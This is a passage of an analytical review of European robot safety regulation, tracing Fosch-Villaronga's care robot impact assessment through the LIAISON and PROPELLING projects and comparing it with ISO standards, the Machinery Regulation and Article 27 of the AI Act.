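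A second project may eventually draw that line more sensibly. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, still at an early stage in April 2026, is meant to set out requirements common to industrial and service robots. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace where public access is restricted or prohibited. This definition reflects the actual danger much better than asking whose life the robot improves. For example, a corridor reserved for robots would count as industrial, but a ward full of visitors would not.

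The draft covers cognitive safety in a separate clause on mental stress, about a page long. It also adds a chapter of roughly ten pages on wearable robots, including exoskeletons, with clauses on power loss, joint injuries, unwanted assistive forces, and putting the device on and taking it off. None of the chapter's headings mentions fear, although a manufacturer could consider fear of falling under mental stress. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which is binding, may do more to address such fear. From 20 January 2027 it replaces the directive European manufacturers have relied on, and its safety requirements refer to psychological stress caused by interaction with a machine. It is still unclear how strictly authorities will apply this to care robots.

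Progress is smaller for children and older people. ISO cites standards on ergonomic design and on how fast people approach a machine, and in a footnote it requires manufacturers to consider whether the figures suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". This is sensible, but manufacturers have to find better figures themselves.

The standard has a new clause on cybersecurity and data privacy. By including it, the committee weakened the argument that privacy doesn't belong in a product-safety standard. At least part of the clause is justified on safety grounds, because someone who breaks into a robot's controls can make it hit people. But the clause is only about a page long, and developers will still need data protection law to know whether the robot may collect the data at all. The standard's scope remains "limited primarily to human safety", which leaves out dignity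 and fair access.

The largest change is that ISO deleted the clauses on person carriers, which CRIA relied on, and the draft contains no requirements for transporting people. Whether a wheelchair is a wheeled passenger carrier would no longer matter under the standard, because it would cover neither. The developer of a machine like the i-Resyone could still use the general clauses on batteries, braking and navigation. For the risks of carrying a passenger, such as tipping her out, the developer would need another standard or would have to work out the controls independently.

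## From a compliance tool to evidence for regulators

A developer who carries out a CRIA may learn things that would be useful to regulators. For example, a company making a bed that turns into a wheelchair might find that no certificate covers the transformation. It can add a safeguard and record it in the assessment, but the record stays in the company's files, and the next developer has to discover the same gap. Fosch-Villaronga acknowledged this problem in the conclusions of his thesis, where he wrote that lawyers see impact assessments merely as accountability tools, meaning ways for a developer to show that it has met its legal duties. Completing one does not update the law, which he thought was a waste, especially where a technology has no specific law. He sketched a way to pass developers' findings on to regulators.

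### How the feedback would work

The proposal begins with software that shows developers which rules apply to them. The nearest precedent was Regulatory Robot, a website that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission launched in 2016. Manufacturers answer simple questions about a product and get basic guidance on its safety requirements. Fosch-Villaronga liked that manufacturers have to go through it separately for each product, but he found it of little use to roboticists. He was thinking of machines like a wheelchair at the University of Pittsburgh with a robotic arm that opens doors and fetches glasses of water. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University were working on a similar arm that could feed the user. He wanted the proposed software to list the safeguards for the wheelchair, the arm and the feeding function together.

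Sometimes the software would have no answer because no rule existed. The developer would then tick a box marked "have not found an answer" or describe the problem in a form, and the system would send a report to a competent authority. For this role, Fosch-Villaronga suggested the European robot agency that the European Parliament had called for in 2017 or, failing that, the European Commission's robotics unit, along with national authorities.

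The authority would have to respond. It could publish guidelines, write a protocol, change the law, or let the developer test the robot under relaxed rules in a living lab, where researchers observe people using a new technology in everyday surroundings. The software would store the decision for the next developer with the same question. The stored reports would also show how often developers ran into each problem. Fosch-Villaronga valued these counts because he believed that qualitative studies can identify what is wrong with a law, but that regulators reconsider it only when they see numbers. After a new rule had been in force for a while, officials would evaluate how well it worked, and new robots would start the cycle again.

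He took the duty to respond from an app that lets people in Pittsburgh report bad smells to the county health department, which has to answer every report. The comparison is not very close, because the health department already has air-quality rules to enforce, whereas an authority that hears about the transforming bed may need a new rule, and no agency can promise legislation in response to every submission. An agency could promise a written opinion within a few months, which would probably be enough for most developers.

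Someone would also have to sort the reports by cause, because a missing answer may mean that the law doesn't cover the case, that the software is incomplete, or that the developer misunderstood the question. For example, an exoskeleton maker who is unsure whether her product is a medical device needs guidance more than a new law.

### A compulsory assessment and a Robot Seal

Fosch-Villaronga also concluded that a broad robot assessment could bring clarity if it were compulsory before a robot goes on the market. The European Parliament had asked the Commission to choose between strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault, and an approach based on managing risks. His thesis develops the risk management approach. A compulsory assessment would also improve the feedback, since regulators would hear from every manufacturer and not only from those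 that volunteer.

But a compulsory CRIA would be very hard to fail. Without a threshold for acceptable risk, an authority could check only that a company had filled in all eight headings. Companies would then have a strong incentive to treat the assessment as paperwork. Before making the CRIA compulsory, a legislator would have to add the evaluation step that Fosch-Villaronga left out.

Fosch-Villaronga knew that developers were unlikely to welcome more duties. Roboticists normally see legal compliance as a burden, he wrote, partly because they are not experts in it and partly because nobody tells them exactly what to do. European research programmes also gave no credit in funding decisions for building legal and ethical safeguards into the robot itself, although they required projects to treat their human participants properly.

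Fosch-Villaronga compared robot makers to organic farmers, who must obey ordinary food law but accept stricter rules as well because these add value to what they sell. Robot makers might do the same with ethical guidelines, and his proposed "Robot Seal" would give them something to show their customers. A voluntary seal is compatible with a compulsory assessment if it certifies more than the assessment requires. But people who buy organic food usually eat it themselves, whereas when a nursing home buys a carrier robot, its residents get the benefit of better privacy. A home with a tight budget may not pay extra for that. Public hospitals could create demand by asking for the seal when they invite bids, which would probably do more than appealing to individual buyers.

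### The papers with Heldeweg and the 2019 book

After his doctorate, Fosch-Villaronga moved to the University of Twente in the Netherlands. According to his Robohub profile, he worked there on "RegTech-modes" for the responsible development and use of robots. RegTech is technology that helps people comply with regulation or enforce it, so the project continued the thesis's idea of compliance software.

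At Twente he wrote two papers with the legal scholar Michiel Heldeweg that turned the sketch into a model. The papers connected two normally separate procedures, a developer's assessment of a robot before people use it and a government's evaluation of a law after it has been in force for some time. Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg proposed a shared data repository so that officials evaluating a law could see where it had obstructed developers or left their questions unanswered. The resulting policies would serve as temporary benchmarks, open to revision when new robots or uses appeared.

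This work clearly builds on CRIA. A robot impact assessment is one of the model's components, and the second paper cites the 2015 article that introduced the method. The book *Robots, Healthcare, and the Law* (2019) also builds on CRIA. In it, Fosch-Villaronga devotes a chapter to the method and includes an appendix on how to conduct an assessment. He calls it a "Robot Impact Assessment" there, without the word "care", although the book is about personal care robots.

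### What LIAISON found

LIAISON ("Liaising robot development and policymaking") tried to put the Heldeweg model into practice. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) say in *Report on usefulness of LIAISON* that the project develops that model further, so LIAISON's connection with CRIA is indirect. Instead of an impact assessment, it used the COVR Toolkit, a website that helps developers find directives and standards for their type of robot. The EU-funded robot safety project that produced the toolkit also paid for LIAISON.

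*An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* (Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) describes the method. The team reviewed the literature on three safety standards, for personal care robots (ISO 13482), rehabilitation robots and agricultural machinery. They held three formal meetings with officials and standard-makers, then ran one survey on faults in the standards and another on LIAISON's usefulness. Policymakers had warned them that few robot developers would reply, so they recruited through two European networks, one for healthcare robots and one for farming robots, and held workshops in spring 2021. They collected the answers in a Google spreadsheet, which served as the shared repository.

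Drukarch and colleagues give no total number of participants, but between 15 and 33 people answered each question they report. Among those asked about their experience with standards, 70% used several standards for their devices, 45% said their robot did not fit the standard's category, and 40% did not know whether it was a medical device. In a group of 15, everyone claimed to understand the difference between a standard and a law, but about a third were confused about it. Participants disagreed about whether five years is too long between revisions of a standard. Some pointed out that frequent changes would make standards less dependable, which is a fair objection to any plan to update them continuously.

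On the central question, 28% saw no link between robot development and rule-making. Another 59% said that a link existed but was too complex, and about a third of these added that it lacked openness. Only 7% said simply that a link already existed, and the remaining 7% saw one only between developers and standards organisations.

These figures need some caution because the respondents were few and came from networks interested in robot regulation. Some percentages also do not fit the stated totals. For example, 23% of 33 respondents had reportedly never used a standard, but no whole number of people out of 33 comes to 23%. The comments are more useful than the percentages, because a standards committee could act on them even if only one person had made them. Respondents wanted more concrete examples in ISO 13482, and the team noted that the standard requires robots not to cause an "unacceptable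 risk of harm" without explaining what is unacceptable. In farming, participants could not agree on whether a robot counts as agricultural machinery.

Drukarch and colleagues conclude that LIAISON has proven valuable, but they mostly measured whether people liked the idea. They acknowledge that their research departed from the steps of their model, and they do not describe a case in which a developer reported a gap through the toolkit, an authority responded, and the toolkit then showed the new rule. A representative of the ISO group responsible for ISO 13482 said that cooperation could be very useful, but the group was already revising the standard, so the revision is not evidence that LIAISON had an effect.

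### PROPELLING and the 2025 model

PROPELLING took up another part of the thesis, the use of test sites as a source of evidence. Fosch-Villaronga had suggested that developers start with simulators, where they can try out countless scenarios at almost no cost, then move to test zones and finally to living labs. Part of this idea came from four expert workshops with 43 participants between 2015 and 2017, which Fosch-Villaronga, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2019) describe in *Gathering Expert Opinions for Social Robots' Ethical, Legal, and Societal Concerns*. They say they would have ignored living labs that can inform policy, such as Japan's special "Tokku" zones for robots, if the experts had not pointed them out. PROPELLING resembles the thesis's proposals, but it did not obviously grow out of the four-step assessment.

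The project tested exoskeletons against ISO 13482 to see whether the standard was adequate. Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Science for Robot Policy*. The researchers measured physiological signs of stress in users and concluded that the standard should recognise fear of falling as a hazard. They also found that a protective stop can be dangerous, because a wearer climbing stairs may lose her balance if the exoskeleton halts abruptly. The standard did not make clear when and how such stops should happen. Neither the robots nor the tests took enough account of differences in sex, age, body type and disability. The team proposed changes to the standard, and the European Commission gave the research a product safety award for showing that exoskeletons can affect women adversely.

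This is better evidence than LIAISON's surveys, because a stop on a staircase is dangerous whatever people think of the standard. The summary doesn't give the number of people who wore the exoskeletons or the size of the stress response, so it is hard to judge how far the finding about fear would apply to other users. The evidence does support the concern Fosch-Villaronga raised in his thesis.

In the 2025 article, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues combine the two projects in a five-step model. Researchers identify the law that governs a robot, look for risks and gaps, and run experiments in simulators, test zones, living labs and the market. They then organise the data into information and explain it to policymakers. For example, a test site may record every malfunction, and analysis may show that 30% occur in confined spaces. Policymakers also need to know the cause, such as badly calibrated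 sensors, before they can decide whether to change a standard. The model relies on "knowledge brokers", who understand both the science and the policy process, to provide this explanation.

The article, part of the Safe and Sound project funded by the European Research Council, shows how far Fosch-Villaronga had moved from CRIA. Researchers who study robots on behalf of regulators have largely replaced developers who assess their own robots. The model also starts with the law, whereas CRIA starts with the setting and the robot. Like CRIA, it lacks a method for ranking risks. Its second step is meant to prioritise them, but the article mainly explains where to find them.

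The proposed tests of success are also rather academic. Apart from consulting stakeholders, they are counts of publications, citations and attempts by other researchers to replicate the model. A better measure would be how many reported gaps an authority closed and how long each took to close.

### Disclosure, cost and the missing authority

A company that reports a gap in the law may also be reporting a fault in its own product. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues accept that companies may stay silent about incidents because they fear for their reputation or expect to be sued. They want manufacturers to monitor robots after sale and report problems to a central system modelled on Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. They also observe that incidents will be underreported unless reporting is mandatory and those who report are legally protected.

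EU law already obliges manufacturers of medical devices to report serious incidents, but this duty does not necessarily cover personal care robots. It also concerns accidents, whereas the thesis proposed that developers report doubts about the law before anyone was hurt. An authority could let developers submit such questions anonymously or promise not to use them as evidence against the sender.

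An assessment takes time and money, which is a problem mainly for small firms. Drukarch and colleagues found that smaller and younger companies often lack legal knowledge, and they note that learning the rules and validating a robot's safety takes a lot of time. Fosch-Villaronga replies that software would speed up the search for applicable law, that simulation is cheap, and that Europe already has a network of living labs. These replies are reasonable, but they do not make it less expensive to work through eight kinds of risk or to redesign the robot afterwards. The repository might help more, because later developers could use earlier developers' answers without repeating the work. But this also gives a small company a reason to wait for a competitor to ask the question first.

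The most serious obstacle is the lack of an authority to answer developers' reports. In the thesis, regulators "are forced to give a response", and the scheme depends on this because developers will soon stop sending reports that nobody answers. Eight years later, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues noted that no market surveillance body was dedicated to robots. They hope that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, will adopt their model, and they suggest an EU observatory or a fellowship in robotics policy. Any of these could collect evidence, but none would have to reply to developers. They also admit that elections, interest groups and public opinion may stop policymakers from acting on good evidence.

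### Uptake of the method

Fosch-Villaronga's later work gives little sign that CRIA became a working tool. The 2023 article on LIAISON does not name it, and neither does the 2025 article, in which he and his colleagues relied on LIAISON and PROPELLING to show that their approach was sound. In their 2021 report on healthcare robots, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch made seven policy recommendations, including clearer rules on which robots are medical devices and common definitions of robot autonomy, but they did not recommend an impact assessment.

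The COVR Toolkit came closer to something developers could use straight away. Besides listing standards, it offers a risk assessment tool with typical hazards and step-by-step protocols for measuring whether a robot is safe. It is narrower than CRIA because it covers only safety, and Drukarch and colleagues criticise it for not explaining how standards relate to binding law. But an engineer can follow a protocol for measuring the force of a collision without the legal help that most of CRIA's headings require.

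### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

Two EU laws now require assessments that overlap with CRIA. All three draw on older practice in data protection and machine safety, so the overlap does not show that CRIA influenced the laws.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effect of a high-risk AI system on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. They have to describe how they will use the system and how often, who will be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. These requirements are quite close to CRIA's sequence of context, risks and controls. As at Queen Charlotte, the institution rather than the manufacturer carries out the assessment.

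Article 27 will not cover many care robots. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if Annex III lists its use. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch complained that the list in the 2021 proposal left out healthcare, but they overlooked the rule for regulated products, which could already cover medical devices and machinery. Their complaint applies better to Article 27, which covers only listed systems. A public nursing home whose robot reads residents' emotions would probably need an assessment, because emotion recognition is listed. A home whose robotic carrier uses AI only to avoid collisions probably would not, even if the carrier counted as high-risk under the rule for regulated products. Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for listed systems,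 to December 2027 at the latest.

The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to identify a machine's hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide whether they need to reduce the risk. It therefore includes the evaluation step that CRIA lacks. But it deals with health and safety and leaves out most of CRIA's other headings.

The two laws also differ in what happens to the results. Under Article 27, the organisation has to notify a market surveillance authority of the findings, but the authority has no duty to respond or to pass on what it learns about gaps in the law. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer keeps the risk assessment in its technical file for at least ten years and shows it to the authorities if they ask.
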